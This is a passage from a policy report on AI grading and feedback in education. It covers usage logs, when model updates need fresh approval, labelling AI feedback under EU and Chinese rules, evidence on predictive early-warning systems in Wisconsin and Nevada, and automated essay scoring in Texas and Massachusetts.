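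*Nowak* suggests that students can probably obtain much of an entry under the GDPR, so lecturers should write reasons they would be content for the student to read. This will make some entries blander, but it should also discourage remarks about the student instead of the essay. Utah goes further and requires instructors to be able to explain how they arrived at the final grade. A good log entry would make that explanation easy to write.

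### When the log watches the teacher

The same entry shows that lecturer 12 spent 15 minutes on an essay. Across a term, the log would show who marks fastest, who works at midnight and who disagrees with the software most. A manager could legitimately use that to investigate someone who confirmed 150 marks in an hour, but could also use it to set a target of eight minutes per essay.

Targets would also make the logs less reliable as evidence. Lecturers who expected trouble for a low override rate could change a few marks by one point, and those under pressure to work faster could accept more suggestions. Anyone worried about reading times could leave an essay open without reading it, because the log only measures how long the file was open.

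Article 26 requires that staff be told about the system in advance, but telling them does not limit how a manager may later use the log. A school can set that limit itself, for example by reporting times and override rates only for whole departments, and opening an individual lecturer's entries only for a complaint, an appeal or a specific suspicion that nobody read the essays. Staff representatives should agree the conditions before logging starts.

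Some teachers will object even to that, and they have a point, since no one timed them when they marked on paper. The case for logging is that software now suggests the grade. A university that wants to claim its lecturers, not the software, decide grades needs some evidence, and a lecturer accused of rubber-stamping may need it more. The exact minutes are the most intrusive and least reliable part of the entry, so a cautious school could record only that the lecturer opened the essay before confirming the grade.

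### When a model update needs fresh approval

Software can change after a school has approved a careful procedure for using it. Biranchi Poudyal of Charles Darwin University describes a hypothetical case in Internet Policy Review in which a university approves a tool that helps lecturers prepare feedback. An update then lets the tool propose grades and upload them to the assessment system. The lecturer still clicks "Confirm", but the software has already supplied both the score and the rationale.

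Poudyal reports that the University of Sydney prohibits AI-driven marks in summative assessment but permits approved AI in formative assessment and feedback. If a feedback tool there began to suggest marks for final essays after an update, a lecturer could break the rule by continuing to use it as before. The same update might be acceptable at the University of Melbourne, which lets staff use AI to help evaluate work if they review the output.

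Poudyal would require academic review when a tool moves from feedback to grading, when its role in misconduct decisions changes, or when people start intervening only after results have gone out. An academic with authority over assessment would decide, using evidence from technical and purchasing staff. Students could help identify harms that others had missed.

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Certain planned and documented changes to systems that continue to learn are exempt. A new language model that does the same job might therefore need no new conformity assessment, even if it marks more harshly.

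It might not meet Poudyal's three criteria either, since the tool would still suggest marks and the lecturer would still confirm them. But in the oral exams described earlier, Gemini's average mark was more than three points out of 20 above Claude's, so replacing one with the other halfway through a class would favour some students over others. A university should add any change of model, prompt or rubric as a fourth trigger, and use a short test to decide whether a full review is necessary.

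The university can run the test with little work by keeping 30 essays with reliable human marks, ranging from fails to firsts, and grading them with both the old and new versions. If the difference between the two versions' marks has a standard deviation of 5, the average difference has a standard error of 5/√30, or about 0.9. The test would then usually detect an overall shift of three marks, but could miss a shift of one. It would also be poor at detecting a change that affected only first-class essays, so the university should look at the individual differences as well as the average.

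Utah asks instructors to compare AI and human grading on a sample before using a tool, and to spot-check it during the semester for drift. Suppliers sometimes change a model without announcing it, so the university should also rerun its reference essays before each marking period, even if the version name in the log is the same. If the supplier allows, the safest option is to keep the same version until every student in the class has a mark. If the model has to change halfway through, the university can regrade the earlier essays and ask lecturers to confirm any marks that change, as Treemarks does when a rubric changes.

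## Should AI-written feedback be labelled, and what does the label do?

Schools should label AI-written feedback, especially when no teacher has checked it, although EU law mostly doesn't require this for private comments on a student's work. The drawback is that students rate AI feedback lower once they learn that AI wrote it, but there is much less evidence that they learn less from it. The most useful label would probably show both that AI was involved and whether a teacher checked the comment.

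### A course notice, a visible label and a hidden mark

A school can disclose its use of AI in a general notice for the whole course, a visible label on the feedback, or a machine-readable mark in the file, and each serves a different purpose.

Labelling starts with the course notice. *AI-assisted Grading and Feedback* (Schneider, 2026) offers a model notice for a syllabus, adapted from guidelines at the University of Regina in Canada. The instructor states that they may use an approved AI tool to help draft feedback, that they review and revise all of it, and that a person determines the grade. An instructor who plans to upload any student work explains in advance what they will upload and why, and students can refuse without penalty.

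Only a notice like this comes early enough for a student to object, because the software has already processed the essay by the time a label appears beside a comment. The timing matters in Canada because, as Schneider points out, students generally own the copyright in their assignments, even when their names are removed. But a student can't tell from a statement that an instructor "may" use AI who wrote a particular comment.

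A visible label can. It appears with the feedback, on each comment or once for the whole piece of work.

A machine-readable mark is intended for software, and might be metadata in a file or a statistical pattern in the wording. An auditor might find it useful, but a student reading the feedback normally won't see it, so it doesn't inform them. If a lecturer copies the text into a gradebook, the metadata in the original file isn't copied with it.

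TeachingEnglish also advises teachers to disclose AI-assisted grading in official records or reports. That would inform people who never see the essay, such as another university considering the student's application.

### Wording for three kinds of comment

| Who produced the comment | Sample label |
|---|---|
| AI alone | "AI wrote this comment. No teacher has checked it, and it does not affect your mark. If something looks wrong, ask Dr Lee." |
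| AI drafted it and the teacher edited it | "AI drafted this comment. Dr Lee read your essay, checked and edited the comment, and is responsible for it." |
| The teacher | "Dr Lee wrote this comment." |

The second label is a factual claim about what Dr Lee did, and it is false if she has read only the AI's comments. The software therefore shouldn't add it automatically to everything she approves.

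"AI-assisted" is a poor substitute for any of these labels because it could describe a corrected spelling mistake or a whole page that nobody read. The third label is useful because, in a course that labels only AI comments, a missing label could mean that the teacher wrote the comment or that someone forgot to add the label. The course notice can also solve this by stating that unlabelled comments are the teacher's own.

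If AI suggested a mark, the label needs a separate line about it, for example "AI suggested a mark, and Dr Lee decided yours after reading your essay." The line is needed because a teacher who wrote all of the feedback may still have seen the software's suggested mark first.

### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 contains the Act's rules on disclosing AI interactions and AI-generated content. It has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers systems whether or not they are high-risk. Three of its duties could apply to feedback.

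Article 50(4) probably doesn't apply to a comment on one student's essay. It requires deployers to disclose that text is AI-generated when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define published text as text that a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can access. They exclude private correspondence, even for professional purposes, and texts that circulate only inside an organisation. An exam board that put an AI-written report on national results on its website might have to label it, unless a person had reviewed the report and someone held editorial responsibility.

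Article 50(1) could apply to feedback that goes straight to a student. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Under the guidelines, one prompt and one reply can count as an interaction. A tool that accepts a student's draft and immediately returns comments therefore probably qualifies, and a feedback chatbot certainly does. A tool that shows its draft feedback only to the lecturer does not interact with the student.

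The European Commission says that the exception for human involvement applies only when people have "properly reviewed and sent" the AI's output, and that the mere possibility of human review should not be used to avoid disclosure. If a lecturer releases 150 sets of comments unread, the students are arguably still receiving them from the software. But the duty to disclose falls on the provider, which may be unable to tell whether the lecturer read them.

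Article 50(2) requires providers to put machine-readable marks on generated text, except when the tool only helps with standard editing. This duty appears to cover software that drafts feedback. Oddly, the law may therefore require a mark that the student can't see on a comment that needs no visible label. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate* notes that systems on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

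The EU also published the final version of a voluntary code of practice in June, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data-protection regulator. Faegre Drinker reports that the European Commission has since confirmed the code as adequate. The code helps companies comply with the duties on marking AI-generated content and on published text, so it gives schools no new duty to label private feedback.

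The guidelines are not binding either. The European Commission approved their content on 20 July, and its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said they would apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, now describes them as adopted and offers translations.

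For most marked work, the stronger duty will come from Article 26, which from December 2027 will require schools to tell students about a high-risk grading system. The European Commission says schools can combine this notice with any that Article 50 requires.

### China's labelling measures

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require companies that provide AI generation services online to add both an explicit and an implicit label. For text, the explicit label can be a notice at the start, at the end or at a suitable place in the middle, or a prominent notice in the surrounding interface. The implicit label goes in the file's metadata.

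A commercial app that writes comments on essays for the Chinese public probably falls under China's labelling measures. A school that runs a model only for its own staff has a good argument that it does not. The measures apply to services covered by three earlier regulations, and the one on generative AI expressly excludes educational institutions that use the technology without offering it to the public. The other two have no equally clear exception, so the school's exemption isn't certain.

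Even a covered service can supply text without an explicit label if the user asks. The company must first make the user's responsibilities clear in its user agreement, and must keep a log for at least six months. People who post AI content on online platforms must declare it, but a teacher who sends a comment privately to one student is probably not posting it. China's rules, like the EU's, are mainly meant to stop AI content from misleading the public, and a student can receive unlabelled feedback under either system.

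### Students who knew the source

In a trial published in October 2026, students who received AI feedback revised their essays about as well as those who received teacher feedback, but reported less motivation. Liu and Shi randomly assigned 312 undergraduates at one university to AI feedback, teacher feedback or no substantive feedback, and analysed the results of 287 (*As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, 2026).

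The students had 45 minutes to write about 400 words on whether universities should require a course in AI. A week later they read their feedback for 15 minutes, answered a questionnaire and revised the essay. One instructor had written the teacher feedback, spending about 15 minutes on each essay. A Qwen model had written the AI feedback, which nobody edited. Both kinds followed the same rubric and averaged about 300 words. Two raters scored the essays without knowing which feedback each student had received.

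| | No feedback | AI feedback | Teacher feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised essay, out of 100 (adjusted) | 48.3 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| Intrinsic motivation, 1 to 7 | 4.61 | 4.90 | 5.16 |
| Usefulness of the feedback, 1 to 7 | not compared | 4.82 | 4.80 |
| Connection to its source, 1 to 7 | not compared | 4.12 | 4.65 |

The essay scores for AI and teacher feedback differ by 0.12 points before rounding. The 90% confidence interval runs from 2.4 points in the teacher's favour to 2.7 in the AI's, so there could still be a small real difference.

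Average scores fell from 61.7 on the first drafts to 52.5 on the revised essays, and feedback of either kind only made the drop smaller. Liu and Shi suggest that students ran out of time while restructuring their essays and had little reason to try hard because their credit depended only on attendance.

All the students knew where their feedback came from, so the trial can't isolate the effect of a label. The gap in motivation could come from knowing that a machine wrote the comments or from the comments themselves. Liu and Shi propose varying whether a teacher endorses AI-generated comments, which would be a good test of the second label in the earlier table.

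### Ratings before and after the source is revealed

A better way to isolate the label's effect is to have students rate feedback, tell them who wrote it, and ask them to rate it again. Since the words stay the same, a change in the rating can't come from their quality. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), Nazaretsky and colleagues did this with comments written by people and by AI. Students rated the AI's comments lower after learning the source, especially for genuineness, and considered the human providers more credible.

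Some of this is probably bias. But a student who thought a teacher had responded to their essay, and then learns that no teacher did, has good reason to call the comment less genuine, even though the advice in it is as good as before.

Ratings are also a poor guide to how much feedback helps. In *Teacher, peer, or AI*, Weidlich et al. (2025) hid the source of the feedback from students. The students rated teacher feedback as less fair and harder to accept than feedback from peers or a language model, and were less willing to revise in response to it. Yet the teacher feedback improved their work most, and the language model's improved it least. So a label that makes students like AI comments a little less won't necessarily make their work worse.

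Studies that rely on students' guesses are harder to interpret. *AI, Expert or Peer?* cites a 2024 study in which students rated AI feedback more highly when they mistook it for human feedback than when they identified it correctly. Believing that a human wrote the feedback may have raised the ratings, but students may also have been more likely to think that good feedback came from a human. In contrast, the same review cites Kao and Reynolds (2024), who found that second-language writing students who believed an automated system had produced their feedback did better than those who thought a teacher had.

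Students will guess who wrote their feedback if nobody tells them. In one part of *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), students on a writing course identified the source correctly every time. In another part, they recognised human feedback 81% of the time but feedback from a large language model only 51% of the time. Without labels, a teacher who writes every comment personally may not get credit for it.

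### Are labels worth the cost?

The simplest argument for labelling AI-written feedback is honesty. Even an accurate comment can mislead a student about who read the work, as Swanson's automatically returned comment did.

A label also helps students challenge feedback, because a student who knows that AI wrote a comment can ask what the teacher told it about them. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) reports on a Stanford study by Mei Tan and Lena Phalen, who had four language models comment on 600 essays by 13- and 14-year-olds and varied the description of the student. In one example, the model corrected an English learner's spelling and capital letters but asked a student with no description for more evidence. The English learner could not tell from their own feedback that classmates got better advice. The models, which included GPT-4o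 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

It is less clear whether labels protect trust in the teacher. In interviews for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), one teacher would always tell students about AI use, because they recognise AI text anyway. Another accepted disclosure for assessment, but not for welcome notes and personal remarks meant to show care. A third would tell older students but shield younger ones from knowing. The third position is hard to defend, because younger children are the least able to recognise AI text themselves.

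The one student interviewed accepted AI wording if it conveyed the teacher's own reading of the work, but not if the teacher had pasted it in unread. For this student, discovering undisclosed AI use would be a reason to seek help from someone else. This is only one student's view, but it suggests that a plain "AI" label may cause students to discount even comments that a teacher has carefully checked. Stating on the label what the teacher did could prevent some of that, though none of these studies has tested such wording.

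The other drawback is that students stop noticing labels. If every comment were labelled, a student with five courses, four assignments in each and eight comments per assignment would see 160 identical labels in a term. The European Commission warns of this "banner blindness" in its guidance on interactive systems, but also considers a general line such as "Services on this website use AI" too vague. One label at the top of each returned piece of work is a reasonable compromise. An unchecked comment should always have its own label as well, but other comments would need one only if the label at the top didn't describe them accurately.

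### When does an edited comment become the teacher's own?

The number of words a teacher changes is a bad measure of how carefully they reviewed AI-written feedback. Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer 'Reliable' Instruction, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a maths tutoring trial with 165 British secondary school students, in which expert tutors could revise an AI's draft replies before sending them. The tutors approved about three in four drafts with few or no edits, but the researchers found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages, so most drafts may have needed little editing. A teacher could also rewrite every sentence of a comment without opening the essay.

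It helps to separate the question of who wrote the words from the question of who made the judgement. Editing changes the answer to the first. For the second, the European Commission's guidelines contain a usable standard, though the Commission wrote it for published text. Under this standard, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance and at least checks the facts. A spelling check or a cursory approval doesn't count. If AI makes a substantive change after the person has signed off, the review no longer covers the text.

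Applied to feedback, that gives fairly clear answers in most cases:

| What happened | Suggested label |
|---|---|
| The teacher wrote the comment and AI corrected the spelling | Teacher-written |
| The teacher made notes on the essay, AI turned them into sentences, and the teacher checked them | AI-drafted from the teacher's notes |
| AI drafted the comment, and the teacher read the essay and changed nothing | AI-drafted and teacher-checked |
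| The teacher reworded the AI's draft without reading the essay | AI-written and not checked against the essay |
| The teacher approved the comment, then AI made it shorter and friendlier | AI-drafted, once the teacher has checked it again |

So a comment can express the teacher's judgement without a single edit, but the teacher still shouldn't claim to have written it.

The hardest case is when a teacher reads the AI's draft, discards it and writes a new comment. The teacher wrote every word, but the draft may have influenced which weaknesses they noticed, much as a suggested mark can anchor a grade. A strict rule would still require a label, but few students would learn anything useful from it, and the usage log can record that the teacher saw a draft first.

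## Why bar automatic academic warnings as well as grades?

An academic warning can affect a student more than any single mark, and software that predicts failure is often wrong about most of the students it flags. In Wisconsin, nearly seven in ten of the students whom a state model labelled high-risk graduated on time. That error rate is tolerable if a flag only prompts an adviser to look at the student's record, but not if it triggers a formal notice. The argument for a ban is weaker when a fixed rule triggers the warning, such as whenever a student's average falls below 40, and teachers have confirmed every mark in that average.

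### Alerts, predictions and formal notices

People use the word "warning" for three different things.

| Message | Example | Is it AI? | Effect on the student's standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold alert | "This student's average is below 40" | Probably not | None by itself |
| Prediction | "This student has a 60% chance of failing the year" | Usually | None by itself |
| Academic warning | A letter saying that the student may lose their place | Only if AI determines who gets it | Formal |

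*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) points out that an early-warning system can be a simple rule about grade averages, with no machine learning. In a 2024 report, Farida Shaheed, the UN's special rapporteur on the right to education, used a common definition of AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Under that definition, a program that only checks whether an average of 38 is below a cutoff of 40 probably isn't AI, because it infers nothing.

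A ban on AI warnings stops a prediction from automatically becoming a formal notice, but it probably doesn't stop software from sending a warning to every student whose average is below 40. A ban on *automatic* warnings would stop both, so a school needs to word its rule carefully.

Threshold rules treat everyone alike, and students can check the arithmetic, but the program may lack information that a person could check in a few minutes, such as whether a mark is missing because the student was in hospital or whether an exam board is about to change one. The rule also depends on accurate marks. AI tends to mark weak work too high, so an average built on unconfirmed AI marks could keep a struggling student above the threshold of 40 and prevent an alert.

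The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (DPI) kept its predictions separate from formal status. It notes that its risk score is not the same as the definition of "Children At Risk" in state law.

### How an early-warning model works

An early-warning model learns from former students whose results are known. It looks for patterns linking their records to those results, then applies the patterns to current students.

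Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) estimated how likely middle-school students were to finish high school on time. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the inputs included attendance, suspensions, changes of school, and state test scores in English and mathematics. The model also used the student's school and demographic attributes. PBS Wisconsin reports that the demographic attributes included family income and, more controversially, race.

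*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of the system. Each year, the state trained a new model for each grade, using the five most recent cohorts with known outcomes. The data are always old because outcomes aren't known until students finish high school. For eighth-graders in 2020–21, the state trained the model on students who had been in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

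The model gave each student a score from 0 to 100 and a margin of error, usually about 3 points. The state then applied a cut-off of 78.5. A student with a score of 75 was high-risk, because the whole range from 72 to 78 was below the cut-off. A student with 77 was moderate-risk, because the range from 74 to 80 included the cut-off. A student with 85 was low-risk, because the whole range was above it.

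Perdomo and colleagues report that the state chose the cut-off of 78.5 to balance the number of students in each category, and schools could set their own. Nothing in the data makes 78.5 the right number. By moving the cut-off, a school could change which students were labelled "high-risk" without learning anything new about them.

### False alarms among 1,000 students

Suppose 100 of 1,000 students will fail the year without help. A hypothetical model flags 70% of those 100 and wrongly flags 15% of the 900 who will pass. It flags 70 + 135 = 205 students, of whom 135 (66%) would have passed anyway, and it misses 30 who will fail without help.

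A stricter or looser cut-off swaps one kind of error for the other:

| Cut-off | Failing students flagged | Passing students flagged | Share of flags that are false alarms | Failing students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 45 | 53% | 60 |
| Middle | 70 | 135 | 66% | 30 |
| Loose | 90 | 360 | 80% | 10 |

In general, the share of flagged students who would have passed is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + ps}$$

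where $p$ is the failure rate, $s$ is the share of failing students the model flags, and $f$ is the share of passing students it flags. There are so many false alarms mainly because most students pass. If 30% of students failed instead of 10%, the middle cut-off would produce 210 correct flags and 105 false alarms, so only a third would be wrong.

An overall accuracy figure can hide all this. At the middle cut-off, the model classifies 835 students correctly, or 83.5%, but a program that flagged nobody would classify 90% correctly. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) cites a model that predicted final grade outcomes with about 94% accuracy by week 6. A university can't tell whether 94% is good without knowing the failure rate.

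### How accurate was Wisconsin's system?

Perdomo and colleagues analysed scores for about 215,000 eighth-graders. The model ranked students fairly well by one measure. If you picked one student who graduated on time and one who didn't, it would have given the graduate the higher score about 80% of the time.

The label was a weak judgement on any one student, though. Of every 1,000 students, the state labelled about 110 high-risk, 60 moderate-risk and 830 low-risk. Up to 77 of the high-risk students graduated on time, and about 25 of the low-risk students did not.

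Some of the 77 may have graduated because the label brought them help, in which case their warnings were not false alarms. But even if the label raised every high-risk student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, about the study's estimate for students near the cut-off, that would account for only five or six of the 77 graduations.

The scores were also too pessimistic, especially for White students. The state told schools that a student with a score of 60 resembled earlier students, 60% of whom had graduated on time. But White students with scores of about 35 graduated at a rate of 80%, as did non-White students with scores of about 60. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would have put White students ahead of non-White students who were equally at risk.

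That seems to conflict with an investigation by the news site The Markup, which concluded that the system didn't work and might be negatively affecting how teachers saw students of colour. The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) summarises that finding and publishes students' reactions. One student objected to labels that "make people feel less than" and wanted the state to use the predictions to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas instead.

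Both findings can be true, because the rate of false alarms depends on how many students in each group fail to graduate on time. In 2019–20, more than 94% of White students and 75% of Black students in Wisconsin graduated on time. Suppose there are 100 students in each group, and 30% of those flagged in each group will not graduate on time. If the model flags 10 White students, it wrongly flags 7 of the 94 who will graduate on time. If it flags 40 Black students, it wrongly flags 28 of the 75 who will. A Black student who will graduate on time is then five times as likely to be flagged as a White student who will, even though flagged students in both groups are equally likely to graduate on time. The numbers of flags are invented, but any model will tend to have this problem if the groups' graduation rates differ as much as Wisconsin's.

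### Did the label help students graduate?

Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below the cut-off for the high-risk label. These students had almost the same scores but different labels, so a sudden difference in graduation rates at the cut-off would probably come from the label.

Labelling students high risk instead of moderate risk raised their chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6, so the true effect could be large or zero. The analysis covered 1,888 students near the cut-off, in districts that used the system at least once a year. It can't show what the label did for students with much lower scores.

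Early-warning systems had little effect in experiments elsewhere. In a randomised trial with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, one such system slightly reduced chronic absence after a year. Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on the other outcomes measured, such as suspensions or low grade averages, although *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* reports that the same trial also reduced course failure. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

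One explanation is that schools didn't know what to do with the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) says that Wisconsin gave them no prescriptive guidelines for acting on a score and did not systematically record what help students received. Even a correct prediction that a student will fail can be useless if the school has no tutor to offer.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. They calculate that choosing which students to help by the characteristics of their schools and districts would have raised graduation by at least as much as using individual scores, without labelling anyone by their own record. They caution that this may not hold in places with a different social geography.

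Wisconsin withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (DPI) said it was pausing the system to explore tools that better met the needs of schools and students. On-time graduation reached 92% in 2024–25, the highest since the current measure began in 2009–10, according to DPI's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. That rate is weak evidence about whether the system was useful, because most of those students were in middle school while it was running.

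### Nevada's at-risk score

Nevada uses a similar prediction to distribute money. The company Infinite Campus gives each student a score from 50 to 150, which can change daily, according to Education Week (2024). Some other states use the score to find students who need help. In Nevada, if a student has a low score on 1 October, their district gets an extra 35 cents for every dollar of basic state funding.

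*Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the scheme for the state of Nevada. The model scores students using about 70 pieces of information, and the state labels the lowest-scoring fifth at-risk. Even if every student improved, a fifth would still be labelled at-risk. The label applied to 46% of Black students, 23% of Hispanic students and 9% of White students.

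The score was also unstable. Of the 63,047 students who qualified for the money in 2022–23, 47% no longer qualified a year later. Some had left the state's public schools or moved into another funding category, but 27% of the original group lost the status because their score had changed. Some of these students may have improved. Even so, a university that sent formal notices based on such a score would have to withdraw more than a quarter of the notices within a year.

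The evaluation did not test whether the predictions came true. Tanner and colleagues found that students the model labelled at risk had much lower test scores, and took this as a sign that it identifies students who need support. But academic performance is one of the model's inputs, so some of that relationship is built in.

In Nevada, wrongly flagging a student brings the school money, so the worse mistake is missing a student who needs help. With formal warnings, the false alarm is worse, because it tells a student who would have passed that their place is at risk. The same model could therefore be acceptable for funding but not for warnings. Its use in funding still needs scrutiny. The Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* reports concerns that the formula is secret, which makes it hard for a district to challenge a student's score.

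### Early help without a formal notice

The best reason to automate warnings is that people notice struggling students too late. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, about 6,000 students a year dropped out of the state's public schools, mostly in the last two years of high school, but the signs typically appeared in middle school. A counsellor with hundreds of new students can easily overlook a quiet one whose attendance is slipping, whereas software can check every record each week.

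Automatic warnings can still miss students. Wisconsin's model gave no score to students with too little data, such as those who had just moved from another state, and the state had to remind schools that a missing score did not mean a student was safe.

A private prompt to an adviser keeps most of the benefit. With the middle cut-off in the earlier example, 205 prompts at 15 minutes each would take about 51 hours. Each of the 135 students who would have passed anyway would take up a quarter of an hour of an adviser's time and perhaps get a friendly email. If the software sent academic warnings instead, all 205 students would get a letter saying that their place was at risk, and the 70 who really were failing would probably need a tutor more than a letter.

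Vietnam's draft higher-education circular seems intended to allow this kind of use. Tiền Phong's *Dự thảo Thông tư mới của Bộ GD&ĐT* reports that universities could use AI to forecast risks and identify what support each student needs, as long as they respected privacy and did not discriminate. Greece's ban on profiling students would probably rule out even a private prompt in its secondary schools.

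*Contrasting Prediction Methods for Early Warning Systems at Undergraduate Level* (2016) describes Course Signals, a system at Purdue University in Indiana that showed students a traffic light indicating their chance of passing a course. A red light has no formal effect, and it reaches the student, who is best placed to act. But it can also discourage someone who would have passed, and there may be nobody available to explain what it means.

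An adviser can ignore a private prompt. Many Wisconsin schools apparently did, since about a third of districts did not use the system regularly. The school could set a deadline for the adviser to respond and have the software pass the case to a colleague if the adviser misses it. The software should not send the student a warning instead, because the warning would then go out without anyone's approval, which is auto-confirmation again.

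The other weakness is that the prompt may change how the adviser sees the student. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces injustice however accurate it is, partly because it continues a history of stigmatising the "dropout". Keeping the prediction private does not answer that objection. It would help to show the adviser the facts behind the flag, such as "missed six of the last eight classes", instead of the score. The adviser can ask the student about missed classes, but neither of them can do much with a score of 34.

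Any formal notice the adviser then issues should be based on what the student has done, such as failing two courses, because a student can dispute a failed course but has no way to disprove a prediction.

### AI detectors

An AI detector's flag can also start a formal misconduct process. The arithmetic is the same. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Eighteen honest students then come under suspicion, one in six of those flagged. The share could be much higher among students writing in a second language, whose work older detectors flagged very often.

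Under Russia's recommendations, a detector's result is not unconditional proof of a violation, because detectors make mistakes, the Russian news site Life.ru reports. The teacher has the final say and can ask for drafts or talk to the student about the essay. A student who wrote the essay should be able to discuss it. The drafts and the conversation should decide the case, and a teacher should not start one with only a detector's percentage.

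## Could a machine give the final mark if students can appeal to a person?

A machine could reasonably give the final mark in a large standardised test if people mark the doubtful scripts before results come out and keep checking a random sample. Appeals alone are not enough, because they help only students who complain, and almost nobody complains about a mark that is too high. Final machine marks are harder to justify in a single university course, which rarely has enough human-marked scripts to show which of the machine's marks are doubtful.

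### The case for letting the machine decide

The best argument for final machine marks is that having teachers confirm the marks doesn't work very well. The Greek teachers corrected only about half of the error when a suggested mark was too harsh, and a reviewer checking an accurate AI may make about as many grades wrong as they correct. A school might therefore do better to let the machine mark routine scripts on its own and have people mark the rest.

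A machine can also apply one standard to millions of scripts, which thousands of examiners can't. In *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), a case in the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals, Andrew Ho of Harvard University testified that automated grading "saves time, saves money" and does better than a second human reader would. Ho appeared for the state and sits on a committee that advises it on its tests. He was describing an engine trained on answers that people had already scored, so his claim doesn't extend to a teacher who pastes a rubric into a chatbot.

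Speed and cost matter so much for the same reason. The 2024 Texas tests produced about 15.8 million written answers, and the state had 21 days by law to score and report them. Texas estimated that scoring everything by hand would cost $15–20 million more. A machine alone scored about three-quarters of the answers, which saved roughly $1.30 to $1.70 on each.

The Austin Chronicle reports a smaller net saving of about $9.8 million between 2023 and 2024, when the state hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers than the year before. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports a smaller drop in staffing, from about 6,000 temporary scorers to fewer than 2,000.

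The money matters partly because Texas had just redesigned its tests to include six to seven times as many written answers. If the state had to pay people to read them all, it might well go back to more multiple-choice questions. Students would then get more reliable scores but do less writing.

A university would save teachers' time. In the earlier example, a lecturer needed 25 hours to check AI marks on 150 essays and 37.5 hours to mark them from scratch. If software sent the lecturer only 28% of the essays, about the share that people score in Texas, marking those 42 would take 10.5 hours. The lecturer could spend the time saved on teaching, though the university could also assign them more students.

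### How Texas divides the scripts

Texas has used an automated engine since December 2023 to score most written answers in its state tests (STAAR). High-school students must pass some of these tests to graduate. The engine is closer to the older essay-scoring systems described earlier than to ChatGPT.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the state scored 9.7 million reading and writing answers. Its counts work out as follows:

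| Why an answer went to a person | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Random check | 9.6% |
| Unusual answer, such as one with many unfamiliar words | 2.3% |
| Low confidence in the engine's score | 16.4% |
| It didn't; the machine's score was final | 71.7% |

A second model finds the doubtful answers by predicting whether the engine's score would match a person's. The tenth of answers with the lowest predicted chance of a match go to a human scorer. More than a tenth went to human scorers because Texas used two versions of the engine. During the test period, it retrained the engine on that year's random sample of human scores and rescored every answer. An answer went to a human scorer if either version's score was flagged.

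Human scorers never see the engine's score, which avoids anchoring, and the human score is final. Two people score each essay sent for human marking, and an expert decides if their scores differ by more than one point on either of the two criteria.

The engine did much worse on the low-confidence answers than on the others, as expected if the flag works. All 24 questions met the performance criteria on the random sample. But those criteria allowed the engine's kappa against human scores to be as much as 0.10 below the kappa between two humans, and the report evaluated an engine made by Cambium Assessment, which helped run the scoring.

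The automatic zeros are the weakest part of the design. Software gives a 0, without human review, to any essay that has fewer than nine words or is mostly copied from the test. In third grade, 9.6% of essays got a zero for being too short and 5.4% for copying, about 54,000 essays in all. Most of these zeros are probably right, but a school would most want a person to check extreme scores like these.

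Texas uses the same hybrid method in TELPAS, its proficiency test for students learning English. From fourth grade upwards, the engine scores the written and spoken answers. The method suits a large test like this because many students answer the same questions, so the state can collect human scores for each question before relying on the engine.

### The Massachusetts essays

A machine whose marks agree well with people's in trials can still fail in use. The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) received a report on a pilot in which an engine's scores very closely matched those of expert human scorers. The state then tested the engine on nearly 400,000 more answers after the official results had come out, so the test could not affect any student's score.

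In 2025, a technical fault gave about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts state tests the wrong score. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), an elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some scores didn't fit the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. A third essay had received 0 out of 7, and the district's assistant superintendent thought it deserved 6.

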